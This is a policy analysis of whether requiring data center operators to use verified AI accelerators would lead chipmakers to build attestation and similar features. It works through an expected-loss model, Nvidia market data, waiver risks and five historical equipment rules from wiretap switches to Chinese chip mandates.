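Suppose a chipmaker is designing an accelerator to sell several years from now. Its total margin on the chip, M, is the chip's revenue minus the costs of making and selling it. A share s of that margin comes from covered buyers, meaning operators subject to the duty. If the duty is in force when the chip ships and the chip lacks the feature, the chipmaker loses s × M.

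It may be able to sell some of those chips to other buyers. If it recovers a fraction r of the lost margin in this way, the net loss is s × (1 − r) × M. The loss is also uncertain, because the legislature may never pass the duty and the regulator may waive it. If q is the chance that the duty is in force and not waived when the chip ships, the expected loss is

q × s × (1 − r) × M.

The chipmaker builds the feature if this amount exceeds the combined cost of the design work, the added cost of making each chip, and the margin lost when uncovered buyers refuse chips with the feature.

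These figures are invented, and the amounts of money could be in billions of dollars. M is 70, q is 0.25 and s is 0.6. The feature costs 0.5 to design and adds 0.5 to manufacturing costs. Uncovered buyers provide the other 40 percent of the margin, or 28. If buyers who provide 5 percent of that 28 refuse the feature, the chipmaker loses another 1.4, which brings the total cost to 2.4.

If the chipmaker could resell none of the lost sales, the expected loss would be

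0.25 × 0.6 × 1 × 70 = 10.5.

This is more than four times the cost, so the chipmaker builds the feature even though it thinks the duty will probably never bind. In a shortage, other buyers might replace 80 percent of the lost margin. The expected loss would then be

0.25 × 0.6 × 0.2 × 70 = 2.1,

which is less than 2.4, so the chipmaker doesn't build it. The decision changes when r reaches about 77 percent.

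The result for the shortage case depends on what happens to the chips that uncovered buyers refuse. Other customers waiting for chips may also take these. If their purchases replaced 80 percent of the margin lost to refusals, refusals would cost 0.28, the total cost would fall to 1.28, and building the feature would be profitable again. In this example, a shortage therefore makes the feature unprofitable only if refusals cause losses that new customers can't make up, such as when a large buyer moves permanently to another chipmaker.

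Voluntary demand also gives the chipmaker a reason to build the feature. If a few customers would together pay an extra 0.5 for it, the benefit in the original shortage case would rise from 2.1 to 2.6, more than the cost. A legislature might get the same result by combining a duty with a small advance market commitment worth just over 0.3 to the chipmaker.

No government has yet imposed this duty on commercial accelerators, so nobody has been able to measure how chipmakers respond to it. Legislatures also have no established estimate of q or r to use. The formula is most useful for identifying which facts would change a chipmaker's decision.

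### Selling two versions

A chipmaker can also sell a verified version to covered buyers and a plain one to everyone else. In the example, the design still costs 0.5. The added manufacturing cost falls to 0.3 because only 60 percent of the chips have the feature. Managing a second version, with its own testing, stock and support, costs 1.0. Buyers who dislike the feature can choose the plain chip, so their objections add no cost. The total is 1.8.

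This is less than the 2.1 at risk in the shortage, so the chipmaker complies, but only for covered buyers. It would do the same without a shortage. The expected loss of 10.5 would then justify putting the feature in every chip, but selling two versions costs 0.6 less.

The duty would then achieve its aim only inside large domestic data centers. Plain chips would go to small operators and to countries without the duty, where smuggling may be the greater concern. A large operator that wanted to hide a training run might also buy plain chips through a smaller company.

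The chipmaker would put the feature in every chip if few uncovered buyers objected. In the example, it would do so if refusals cost it less than 0.8, or about 3 percent of the margin from uncovered buyers. Few of these buyers might object to a firmware check they could switch off, but more might object to one that reported to a foreign government. A shortage also favors a single version if waiting customers will buy the chips that others refuse, since 1.28 is less than 1.8.

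A chipmaker could make two versions from one chip design by putting the same circuit in every accelerator and activating it only for covered buyers. If a later software update could activate the circuit in the other chips, they would be ready for a wider rule. Nvidia already treats customers differently in its tracking policy for foreign cloud companies.

### How much of the market a duty would cover

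Nvidia depends on a few large customers. In its filing for the quarter to July 26, 2026, Nvidia (2026) reported that one direct customer accounted for 16 percent of its revenue. Over the first half of its fiscal year, three direct customers accounted for 16, 15 and 13 percent. In the quarter to October 25, the three largest shares were 14, 11 and 11 percent, according to Libnanews' *Nvidia* (2026).

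These percentages are little help in estimating the covered share, because a direct customer is any company that buys from Nvidia itself, including server makers and distributors. A server maker may supply dozens of operators, and an operator may buy through several server makers. The largest direct customer might therefore not be subject to a duty placed on operators.

The breakdown by type of customer is a better guide. Nvidia reported data center revenue of $107.6 billion for the October quarter. Hyperscale customers, the largest cloud and internet companies, provided $60.1 billion (56 percent), according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). The other $47.5 billion came from specialist AI clouds, industrial companies and other enterprises. Many of the AI clouds probably run sites above a low threshold, but Nvidia doesn't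 report their purchases separately.

The mix of customers also changes quickly. Hyperscale customers provided 48 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue in early 2024, 69 percent in the quarter to October 2025, and 55 percent in the quarter to July 2026, according to the company's quarterly figures. A chipmaker designing a product for 2029 can't assume that the requirement will cover the same share of its sales as it would this year.

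Nvidia's sales figures also don't show how many of its chips go to sites in the United States. Direct customers with headquarters in the United States provided 62 percent of revenue in the July quarter, but Nvidia cautions that the final customer and the shipping address may be elsewhere. If an American server maker buys chips for a site in Malaysia, the revenue counts as American, although a hardware requirement for sites in the United States would not cover those chips.

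Suppose 80 percent of hyperscale purchases and 30 percent of the rest go to sites under the duty. The covered share of October's data center revenue would be

(0.8 × 60.1 + 0.3 × 47.5) ÷ 107.6 = 58 percent,

close to the 60 percent in the example. If the proportions were 60 and 20 percent, the covered share would be 42 percent. Without a shortage, the chipmaker would still stand to lose about 7.4, more than enough to justify the feature. With 80 percent resale, it would stand to lose only about 1.5. Even a separate version for covered buyers would then cost more, at about 1.7. Coverage matters most when chips are scarce.

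Large operators could in theory demand the feature without any law. If one operator provided a tenth of the chipmaker's margin and would certainly leave without the feature, the chipmaker would stand to lose 7 of its 70 in margin, nearly three times the feature's cost of 2.4. But if the chipmaker could resell 80 percent of that business, it would lose only 1.4, less than the feature would cost. The operator would also need another supplier.

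### What the shortage does to the threat

Chips were scarce throughout 2026. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) reports that AI chip production had become the tightest limit on growth in computing power. TSMC's chief executive said in November 2025 that demand was about three times what the company could produce, and TSMC reportedly turned down requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more capacity. In November 2026, Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said demand for Nvidia's products still exceeded supply, according to Tom's Hardware.

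This supports a high value for r, but not necessarily 80 percent. In the example, covered buyers take 60 percent of the chips and uncovered buyers take 40 percent. To replace 80 percent of the lost sales at the same margin, the uncovered buyers would have to take another 48 percent of the chipmaker's output, more than doubling their purchases. If TSMC's three-to-one ratio applied evenly across buyers, the uncovered buyers would want 120 percent of the chipmaker's output and could buy all the chips the covered buyers left.

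But that ratio covers TSMC's advanced capacity as a whole, and customers often order more than they need in a shortage. CNAS describes how buyers double-booked orders after the pandemic, leaving manufacturers with excess capacity. Buyers not covered by the requirement would also need buildings and power for the extra chips, and export controls block sales to many of the foreign customers who might otherwise buy them.

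A chipmaker can quickly replace an uncertain market, as Nvidia did in 2026. In March, regulatory uncertainty stalled Nvidia's sales of H200 chips to China. Nvidia moved its foundry capacity from the H200 to its newer Vera Rubin chips, for which OpenAI, Google and other American companies had already placed confirmed orders. A person familiar with the decision told reporters that Nvidia had to move on to "what it can achieve with certainty".

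This suggests that lost sales may cost a chipmaker little in a shortage. However, the replacement buyers were large American companies, which an American operator duty would cover. If they could no longer use a chip, Nvidia would have to sell it to smaller or foreign buyers, and the H200 case doesn't show how many chips those buyers could take. The case is better evidence about q, because Nvidia preferred firm orders to sales that depended on a government's decision. A duty that might never take effect will therefore probably change its plans little.

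Chip scarcity weakens a requirement that buyers use verified hardware, because a chipmaker with a waiting list has less reason to fear losing any one buyer. CNAS argues that scarcity gives the United States more leverage to ensure that chips go to their most valuable uses, which is true when a government is deciding which countries may import the chips.

A shortage also makes chip area more expensive. If the security blocks Ansari describes meant half a percent fewer chips from the same silicon, a chipmaker that could sell everything it made would lose 0.35 from its margin of 70. This is within the 0.5 the example allows for manufacturing.

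How much a duty to use verified hardware influences chipmakers depends on the market when the compliant chip goes on sale, which may be very different from the market of 2026. TSMC's chief executive has said that supply will not meet demand until 2027, and the head of the memory maker SK Hynix has said the memory shortage could last until 2030. New factories take two to four years to build, and memory makers in particular have a history of building too many. A duty that takes effect during a glut would influence chipmakers far more than the same duty in 2026.

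### Design time and money

Design costs are unlikely to stop a company of Nvidia's size. Nvidia's *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q* (2026) for the quarter ending April 26 shows $61.2 billion in gross profit and $6.3 billion in research and development spending. At that rate, annual gross profit would be about $245 billion. The example's design cost, 0.5 out of 70, would then be about $1.7 billion, or 7 percent of a year's research and development spending. A firmware update should cost much less, although a tamper-resistant meter with its own circuits might not.

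Time is a more serious obstacle. Ansari cites an estimate that developing new governance mechanisms could take up to four years. In that time, control of the legislature could change, or the courts could strike down the duty.

Delay therefore lowers q most for the features that need the most design work. If a duty had an 80 percent chance of being in force one year after its passage but only a 40 percent chance after four years, the expected loss from ignoring it would halve. A legislature could reduce this effect by passing the law early, publishing the technical standard at the same time, and setting a start date that leaves time for one full design cycle. If the date falls sooner, the regulator will have to exempt chips that could not have been redesigned in time.

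Chipmakers are also buying further ahead. At the end of October 2026, Nvidia had $390 billion in commitments for supplies and manufacturing capacity, including $203 billion for fiscal 2028 and $92 billion for fiscal 2029, according to Tom's Hardware. The latest increase came mainly from memory contracts, which don't stop Nvidia from adding a security feature but would leave it with large bills if it suddenly lost covered buyers and couldn't resell the chips. That gives Nvidia more reason to take a likely requirement seriously.

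### Rivals and in-house chips

The threat to a chipmaker is greatest when a rival can supply compliant chips. AMD already advertises attestation on its MI350 accelerators, so if the rule required only identity and firmware checks, buyers would have an alternative should Nvidia drop attestation. If AMD also had a certified location check and Nvidia didn't, covered buyers would have to buy from AMD, and some might stay after Nvidia caught up.

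But a certified rival must also have chips to sell. If covered buyers needed 600,000 accelerators a year and AMD could supply only 60,000 compliant ones, nine-tenths of that demand would go unmet. AMD could ask for more capacity from TSMC, which makes roughly 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, including those of Nvidia and AMD. However, CNAS reports that TSMC's advanced production lines have been running at or above their limits.

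In-house chips put more pressure on Nvidia because their designers are also some of its largest customers. If Google's TPUs met the standard first, Google could use them for covered work and buy fewer Nvidia chips. Google would also have a commercial reason to support a standard that its chips could meet. But Google's production capacity is also limited. CNAS reports that industry analysts cut their forecast of Google's 2026 production from four million chips to three million because of a packaging bottleneck.

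According to Tom's Hardware, an analyst asked Kress whether Nvidia would accept lower margins to defend its market share against custom accelerators, and she largely avoided the question. Nvidia's gross margin of 74.8 percent in that quarter suggests that rivals had not yet forced it to cut prices much.

Some operators have also given up the option to switch chip suppliers. Nvidia has agreed to guarantee part of the lease and power payments for a campus in Ohio with about 4.25 gigawatts of computing capacity, where OpenAI will be the customer. In return, the site will host only Nvidia's AI hardware, with limited exceptions. Each phase has a 20-year lease, and Nvidia's maximum exposure is $105 billion. If the site were required to use verified hardware and Nvidia had no compliant chip, a rival's certified chip would probably be of little use to the operator.

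The same agreement gives Nvidia a reason to comply. Nvidia must pay on its guarantee if the tenant defaults in certain ways, and a tenant that could not lawfully run its chips would find it harder to pay. Under other agreements, worth up to $32 billion, Nvidia receives a share of specialist cloud companies' rental revenue above a guaranteed minimum. In these cases, it could lose money on an idle data center as well as on unsold chips. The formula leaves out losses on idle data centers, so it understates the pressure on a chipmaker that helps finance its customers.

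### The waiver problem

If a verified-hardware requirement took effect on January 1, 2029, and no chipmaker had a compliant accelerator, the regulator could either enforce the law, which would stop large operators from installing new chips, or grant a waiver. According to CNAS, five American companies planned to spend almost $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, mostly on AI infrastructure. At that rate, a three-month halt could delay up to $175 billion of spending, so few regulators would enforce the requirement for long.

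A dominant chipmaker can predict that failing to build the feature will make a waiver more likely, because the regulator has no other supplier to turn to. A small chipmaker doesn't have this leverage. If it misses the deadline while its larger competitors meet it, operators buy from the competitors and data center construction continues.

The value of q therefore differs between chipmakers. For each one, q is the chance that the duty will bind if that chipmaker isn't ready. Suppose the legislature has a 50 percent chance of passing the duty and keeping it in force. If the regulator would then grant a waiver half the time, q is 0.25, as in the example. The chance of a waiver might fall to 10 percent if a rival were ready with enough chips, or rise to 95 percent if the company dominated the market.

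The next table uses the example's other figures to show the expected loss in each case. The cheapest way to comply is to make a separate version for covered buyers, which costs 1.8.

| Chance of a waiver | q | Expected loss with no resale | Expected loss with 80% resale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, rival ready with enough chips | 0.45 | 18.9, builds | 3.8, builds |
| 50% | 0.25 | 10.5, builds | 2.1, builds |
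| 95%, no alternative supplier | 0.025 | 1.05, does not build | 0.2, does not build |

When a waiver is almost certain, the chipmaker doesn't build the feature, even if it couldn't replace any of the lost sales with sales to other buyers. For a dominant company, doubt that the regulator will enforce the requirement can affect this decision more than a chip shortage does.

Relying on a waiver is still risky, because chipmakers don't know one another's plans. If Nvidia waits for a waiver and Google or AMD certifies a chip shortly before the deadline, Nvidia could lose customers while it catches up. The feature would cost little compared with that loss, so a cautious company might build it as insurance. It might also fear that a frustrated legislature would regulate chipmakers directly. The first risk is smaller if the foundry has no spare capacity for the rival, and the second is smaller if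 the legislature is deeply divided.

A legislature can avoid the problem by starting with identity and firmware checks, which a regulator could enforce on new purchases without stopping construction. But this requirement would do little to change chip design. It would mainly make operators use features that chipmakers had built for other reasons, and discourage chipmakers from dropping them.

For newer features, such as location or workload checks, the law could instead make them mandatory 18 months after the regulator certifies a chip that has them and confirms that its maker can supply enough chips. Operators would not face an impossible deadline, and a rival to the dominant chipmaker would have good reason to get certified first. But the dominant chipmaker could delay the requirement indefinitely by not applying for certification, as long as no rival could supply the market.

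The regulator could also charge operators for each unverified chip instead of banning it, which would let construction continue during enforcement. In the example, a margin of 70 might come from revenue of about 100, of which covered buyers pay 60. A 10 percent charge would cost them 6. If the chipmaker had to cut its prices by that amount to keep them, and the law had a 50 percent chance of being in force, the chipmaker's expected loss would be 3, enough to justify the feature. In a shortage, buyers might have to bear four-fifths of the charge. The chipmaker's expected loss would then be 0.6, and even a separate version for covered buyers would be worthwhile only if the charge exceeded 30 percent.

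The regulator could also grant a waiver on the condition that an operator install unverified chips only in small groups with slow outside connections. The data center would not stand empty, but the operator could not use those chips for a large training run. Operators that wanted to train frontier models would then have a strong reason to press chipmakers for verified chips. A chipmaker that waited for such a waiver would keep some sales to covered buyers but risk losing the customers with the largest training runs.

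## What earlier equipment rules on buyers achieved

Governments have used rules on buyers to change other kinds of equipment, and the results offer some evidence of how chipmakers might respond if data center operators had to use verified hardware. Five cases since the 1980s involve telephone switches, shared computers, encrypted telephones, security chips in office computers, and AI accelerators in China. The rules on telephone switches and on accelerators in China applied to the companies that ran the equipment. In the other three cases, the US government mainly set terms for its own purchases.

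### Telephone switches and wiretaps

In the early 1990s, the FBI told Congress that mobile phones and services such as call forwarding were making court-ordered wiretaps harder. Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) in October 1994. According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's audit *The Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2006), CALEA requires telephone companies to ensure that police with a court order can intercept calls on their networks. Most of the work concerned switches, the machines that connect one caller to another. The companies had until October 1998 to comply.

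CALEA resembles an operator duty because it made the company running a switch responsible for what the switch could do. It covered carriers throughout the United States, so almost all the American customers of a carrier-switch maker were subject to it. But makers that ignored the law risked fines as well as lost sales, because Congress also gave them a duty of their own. Under the U.S. Code's *Cooperation of equipment manufacturers and providers of telecommunications support services*, they must supply the features carriers need "on a reasonably timely basis and at a reasonable charge". Another section of the Code lets a court order a maker to comply and fine it up to $10,000 a day, the same maximum as for a carrier.

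#### Four years without a product

The law treats a carrier or maker as compliant if it follows a published industry standard, so both had reason to wait for one. An industry group published the first standard in December 1997. One carrier told the auditors that the software generally takes 18 to 24 months to develop. At that pace, makers who started when the standard appeared would have finished between June and December 1999, well after the original deadline. In September 1998, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) postponed the deadline to June 2000 because no available technology met even the industry's minimum standard.

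The Justice Department also considered the standard too weak and asked for nine more capabilities, such as hearing the other parties on a conference call while the suspect was on hold. The FCC accepted six in 1999. The industry sued, and the court sent four back to the FCC, which confirmed all six in April 2002. The full specification was in dispute for seven and a half years after Congress passed the law.

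#### Public money for the makers

The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General found that by March 1998, carriers had not modified any equipment under the law and the FBI had paid nothing. The FBI then began buying the software for the carriers, who received it free. It agreed to pay Lucent $170 million, Nortel $102 million, Motorola $55 million, Siemens $40 million and AG Communications $30 million, about $397 million in all. By November 2000, agreements with four of the makers covered 85 percent of US switches, according to Gregson (2000), in *DOJ/FBI*.

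The FBI negotiated prices far below the first proposals. But the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's earlier audit, *Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2004), explains that the auditors could not judge whether the prices were reasonable because the makers refused to provide adequate cost data.

The Congressional Research Service's *The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* concludes that the equipment makers eventually fulfilled their obligation. However, they had a legal duty of their own, a finished standard for at least the basic features, and hundreds of millions of dollars in payments, any of which could have led them to comply without pressure from carriers. Little happened before the standard and the money arrived, which suggests that the carriers' duty alone was not enough, but the timing doesn't distinguish the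 effect of the standard from that of the money.

#### Installed but not switched on

After the software was installed on a switch, the carrier still had to activate it before the switch could use it. According to FBI data in the 2004 audit, the software was on 39 percent of wireline switches installed by the start of 1995, 51 percent of newer wireline switches and 85 percent of wireless switches. The FBI estimated that carriers had activated it on only 10 to 20 percent of wireline equipment, compared with about 50 percent of older wireless equipment and 90 percent of newer wireless equipment. These activation estimates are rough, and the audit describes them in one place as shares of all equipment and in another as shares of the software already installed.

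For the 2006 report, five wireline carriers told the auditors that all 1,285 of their newer switches complied, but only 1,624 of their 4,135 older ones (39 percent) did. One carrier had not activated the software on any of its 1,900 older switches.

Much of this gap came from the law itself, which made carriers pay for newer equipment but treated older equipment as compliant until the government agreed to pay for upgrading it. Several carriers were waiting for that money. In 2005, two carriers agreed to activate the software on 1,825 older switches for $4.5 million, or about $2,500 each. At that price, activating it on all 11,742 older wireline switches would have cost about $29 million, which is small compared with what the makers had received. Not every carrier would have accepted that price, since another opened negotiations by asking for $170 million.

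The FCC weakened the deadline further by moving it to 2002 and then 2004 for many carriers, and in 2004 about 400 carriers applied for extensions to 2006. By the time of the 2006 audit, the FBI had never sued a carrier under the law. It said it couldn't, because the exemption for older equipment and the extensions for newer equipment meant that carriers did not yet have to comply. Carriers didn't have to report how many of their switches complied, so neither the FBI nor the FCC knew how many did.

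The delay did less harm than these figures suggest. In 2004, 88 percent of court-authorized wiretaps were for portable devices, and carriers had activated most of the software on their wireless networks. Police said the new features greatly reduced the time needed to start a wiretap. CALEA therefore worked fairly well for new equipment but badly for equipment already installed.

Requiring data center operators to use verified hardware could avoid some of these failures. Attestation would let a regulator check whether a feature is active, which the FBI could not do with telephone switches. But a law that exempted older accelerators until the government paid to upgrade them would give operators a reason to wait, as the carriers did.

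### Secure computers and "C2 by '92"

In the 1980s, the US government began rating how well computer systems protected information when several people used them. Its criteria, known as the Orange Book, defined ratings from D, the lowest, through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1. A C2 system had to identify each user, limit what each could read or change, and record security events. The National Security Agency (NSA) evaluated commercial products against these criteria.

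The Defense Department required its components to provide at least C2 protection on systems handling sensitive or classified information. The target year was 1992, hence the slogan "C2 by '92." A joint bulletin by NIST and the NSA also recommended C2 as a minimum for general use in low-threat settings in government and private industry, but the recommendation was not binding on private companies.

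Evaluated products were not always available when agencies needed them. *Assessing Controlled Access Protection*, a guide for the department, offered a way to assess systems until a suitable NSA-evaluated product existed. This kept agencies' computers running, but it also let makers sell to agencies before passing an evaluation, as a waiver for unverified accelerators would.

Evaluation was also slow. Microsoft released Windows NT 4.0 in 1996. According to Microsoft's *Windows NT C2 Evaluations* (1999), the system did not complete its C2 evaluation until December 1999. If an accelerator took three years to certify, its successor would probably be on sale before the first certified chip reached a data center.

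Still, Microsoft put more than one version of Windows NT through the process and advertised the result, so the rating evidently had some commercial value. It is hard to tell how much the requirement changed what makers sold or agencies bought without a count of the computers that met the target.

#### Digital's canceled security kernel

Digital Equipment Corporation, a leading American computer maker, aimed for an A1 rating, much higher than C2. *A VMM Security Kernel for the VAX Architecture*, by Karger, Zurko and colleagues, describes the system, a layer of software that divided a Digital VAX computer into several virtual machines and controlled what information could pass between them. The team designed it to let customers keep their usual operating systems and programs. They changed the hardware and microcode (the processor's lowest-level instructions) as well as the software.

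Digital canceled the project. Lipner, Jaeger and Zurko (2012), in *Lessons from VAX/SVS for High-Assurance VM Systems*, count the reasons for the cancellation among the project's main lessons. The C2 requirement did not oblige anyone to buy an A1 system. An agency could comply with a product four ratings lower, so the requirement did not guarantee Digital any demand for the extra security it was building.

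The kernel is therefore a poor test of whether makers can trust a promise of demand. It is better evidence that a minimum requirement does little to create demand for products that far exceed it. If a law required accelerators only to prove their identity and firmware, a chipmaker that spent years developing a tamper-resistant workload meter would have no guaranteed buyers for it.

### The Clipper chip

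In April 1993, the White House announced Clipper, an encryption chip meant to protect telephone calls from eavesdroppers while letting police listen with legal authority. Two federal agencies would jointly hold a copy of each device's key, an arrangement known as key escrow. In February 1994, the Commerce Secretary approved the system as a federal standard (NIST, *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)*, 1994). No law required private buyers to use it, but officials hoped federal purchases would create a large enough market to make Clipper the usual choice.

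AT&T had introduced an encrypted telephone attachment, the TSD-3600, in 1992, using an older cipher without key escrow. It recalled those units when the government announced Clipper, according to the Crypto Museum, and released a Clipper version in 1993. The government planned to buy 9,000 units at about $1,000 each, or $9 million. For this one product, a fairly modest promise was enough to change a large company's design, and the change only required AT&T to replace one chip with another.

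The wider market didn't follow the government in adopting Clipper. Matt Blaze, a cryptographer who found a flaw in Clipper's escrow system in 1994, writes in *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)* that the government was the device's only major customer, that most of the units it bought sat unopened in storage for more than ten years, and that AT&T eventually sold the division that made them. The Crypto Museum says the TSD-3600 was the only product to use the chip, and that Clipper was defunct by 1996.

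Blaze blames both key escrow and the high retail price. The chip probably added little to that price, since a programmed one initially cost $26, under 3 percent of what the government paid for a unit. Private customers also had little need to accept escrow when they could buy other encryption or do without. A foreign company would have had an obvious reason to object to the government holding a key, though a person worried about thieves might not have minded.

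Chipmakers' customers could divide in a similar way. But a legal duty on operators to use verified hardware would leave the buyers it covers no lawful alternative, so Clipper is a better guide to what uncovered buyers may do than to what covered buyers may do.

### Security chips in Defense Department computers

The trusted platform module (TPM), the Trusted Computing Group's security chip for ordinary computers, stores keys and can help show that nobody has altered the start-up software. Some of the attestation now available on AI servers developed from this technology.

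In 2006, the Army approved a requirement for TPMs in all its computers. Nextgov's *Army requires security hardware for all PCs* (2006) reported that the Army had already bought Dell and Gateway laptops with TPM version 1.2 that March. The Department of Defense's *Encryption of Sensitive Unclassified Data at Rest on Mobile Computing Devices* (2007) extended the requirement across the department. From July 3, 2007, new servers, desktops, laptops and handheld computers had to include TPM 1.2 or later "where such technology is available". Any part of the department that bought a computer without a TPM when models with one were available had to justify the decision in writing.

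This requirement was easy to meet. In August 2007, Route Fifty's *Presumed sensitive* reported that makers were already building TPMs into virtually all computers they shipped to corporate and government customers. TPMs had therefore mostly spread through office computers before the department-wide rule. The Army's demand may have helped a little earlier, but its March 2006 purchase shows that two manufacturers were already selling suitable laptops before it announced its requirement.

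TPMs remained common. The NSA (2024) describes them as embedded in most enterprise computing systems. The Defense Department's requirement may have discouraged manufacturers from dropping the chip to save money, and it gave them a reason to support at least version 1.2. Microsoft probably had more influence over the wider market. Most personal computers run Windows, and Windows 11, released in 2021, officially requires TPM 2.0, which gives manufacturers a strong reason to include the chip.

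The department wanted TPMs partly for encryption products that had not yet appeared, so a computer could have the right chip and gain little security from it. NSA's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Use Cases* (2024), published 17 years after the directive, recommended uses for the chips beyond those the department required. Buying hardware early can make sense, because adding chips to thousands of laptops once the software arrives is expensive. But a law that counted TPMs on invoices would have overstated the department's protection.

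The closest parallel is a rule requiring accelerators to prove their identity and firmware. It too would probably be a nominal success from the first year, because suitable chips are already on sale.

### Domestic chips in Chinese data centers

The only case involving AI accelerators comes from China. Beijing reportedly required data centers to get more than half their chips from domestic makers. Thubron's *China bans Nvidia, AMD, and Intel AI chips from state-funded data centers* relays a later Reuters report that new state-funded projects had to use only domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel their orders, while officials would decide case by case on projects further along. Reuters's sources did not know whether the guidance applied nationally.

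Coverage could be very wide because most Chinese data centers have received some state funding. Beijing has also drafted a five-year plan to spend about $295 billion on a national network of data centers that use at least 80 percent domestic technology, according to The Decoder's *Beijing's $295 billion AI buildout would require 80 percent domestic chips*.

These rules favor chips based on where they come from, so Huawei could comply without adding any feature, while no design change would let Nvidia comply. The rules can therefore show whether a government can shift sales between groups of makers, but not whether a maker will redesign a chip to keep its customers.

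#### What happened to sales

The research company IDC counted about 4 million accelerators shipped in China in 2025 and 2 million in the first half of 2026. The table combines IDC's figures as reported in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* (2026) and The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (2026).

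| Maker | Shipments in 2025 | Share | Shipments in first half of 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,200,000 | 55% | 678,000 | 34% |
| Huawei | 812,000 | 20% | 572,000 | 28% |

All Chinese makers together had 41 percent of the market in 2025. In the first half of 2026, Huawei and the next four Chinese companies alone had 47 percent. Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026).

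Other estimates show a much faster change. Tom's Hardware reports that the research firm TrendForce expected domestic makers to win nearly 90 percent of the market in 2026, up from the roughly 50 percent it predicted in December 2025. In May 2026, Nvidia's Jensen Huang put the company's Chinese share at zero. These figures may not measure the same thing, because TrendForce's forecast concerns high-end chips and IDC did not say which Nvidia products it counted or whether it included smuggled ones.

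Chinese makers sold more chips, but Beijing's rules are only one possible cause. Chinese buyers might have turned to Huawei in large numbers without those rules, because American export controls had already barred Nvidia from selling its best chips in China. In late 2026, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance began moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to domestic chips after the United States restricted their use of rented computing abroad, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*.

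Domestic supply also limited the effect. Nvidia's shipments in China fell by about 530,000 chips, or 44 percent, in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier, while Huawei's rose by less than 272,000. Chinese foundries could not make enough advanced chips, and the price of Huawei's leading accelerator reportedly rose about 20 percent. The rule raised the reward for a compliant maker faster than that maker could expand, as rules on buyers can do in a shortage.

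Beijing was also inconsistent. In January 2026, it allowed the same three technology companies to import large numbers of Nvidia's H200 chips, according to HWSW's *Megcsipkedték a kínai gyártók az Nvidiát a helyi piacon* (2026). The Business Times' *Chinese AI chipmakers poised to gain from Beijing's tech push* (2026) reported that US officials later called actual H200 shipments "trivial". Even so, the permission shows that a government strongly committed to domestic chips may allow an exception when its largest companies want better ones.

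Chinese makers invested anyway. They could expect the Chinese government to support them for years, and the US government might block their foreign competitors whatever China decided. If the United States required operators of large data centers to use verified accelerators, the makers of those accelerators would have much less protection, because competitors could add the verification feature within a few years.

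### Comparing the cases

The table sets out the four conditions that seem most likely to explain the different results.

| Case | Covered share | Credibility | Product ready at the start? | Resistance from users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiretap law | Nearly all US carriers | Weak after repeated extensions | No | Strong, over cost and scope |
| C2 computers | Defense Department systems | Weakened by the interim approach | Not for every need | Unclear |
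| Clipper | Federal buyers only | A real but small purchase | Yes, one telephone device | Strong, over key escrow |
| TPMs | Defense Department purchases | Strong, because compliance was easy | Yes, widely sold | Little sign of any |
| Chinese accelerators | Potentially most data centers | Strong, with exceptions for some buyers | Yes, but slower and scarce | Some, because buyers preferred Nvidia |

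Covering most of a market did not guarantee quick compliance. CALEA covered almost the whole American market for carrier switches, yet manufacturers had no compliant product when the deadline arrived. The Defense Department bought only some of the world's computers, but it got its TPMs almost at once. The obvious explanation is that computer manufacturers already had products ready, while switch makers had not even received a standard.

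The share of the market a rule covers matters more for whether a feature spreads beyond regulated buyers. The Clipper chip had almost no customers outside the federal government, so it stayed in one product. Under CALEA, telephone subscribers who disliked wiretap features could not easily find an American carrier that was exempt, and switch makers had little reason to develop a version without those features for the US market. An accelerator chipmaker would be somewhere between these cases, with large regulated customers at home and many foreign customers the rule doesn't cover.

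It is harder to judge whether the deadlines were credible, because governments usually granted extensions when products were missing, and products were missing partly because makers expected extensions. In 1998, the FCC had little choice but to grant an extension, since no carrier could have bought suitable technology. Later extensions are stronger evidence that the deadlines lacked credibility, because by then makers had the software for many switches and the remaining problem was often who would pay to activate it. A chipmaker using the earlier decision rule would think a deadline less likely to hold after seeing a record like this.

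How much users resisted a feature depended on what it did and whether they could avoid it. Laptop owners could leave a TPM unused and not be affected by it, but Clipper let a third party decrypt private calls. In this respect, proof of identity and firmware is more like a TPM, while a location report sent to a foreign government is closer to Clipper.

### How far five cases can go

Five cases are too few to estimate how often rules on buyers work. They also come from different industries and decades, and several conditions changed together in each one. Switch makers received a standard and public money at almost the same time, and Chinese chipmakers gained from the rules of two governments. Neither case had a comparable market without the rule, so nobody can separate the rule's effect from the other causes.

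The selection of cases is probably uneven too. Disputes, audits and canceled products leave plenty of records, but a manufacturer that quietly adds a feature because a few large customers ask for it may leave none. The cases may therefore make rules on buyers look less effective than they are.

These earlier cases are more useful for showing what can go wrong. A maker can deliver a feature that buyers never turn on, as happened with telephone switches, and a government can buy thousands of devices without creating a wider market, as happened with Clipper. One example of each failure shows that it is possible, but not that it is likely with accelerators.

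The main argument for a duty on operators is that requiring private buyers to use verified hardware can, by itself, lead a dominant chipmaker to build a feature it has not yet designed. None of the five cases tests this. CALEA comes closest, but Congress also put a duty on equipment makers, and the FBI paid them. None of the cases shows a duty on private buyers alone clearly succeeding or clearly failing.

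## Rules on buyers compared with rules on chipmakers

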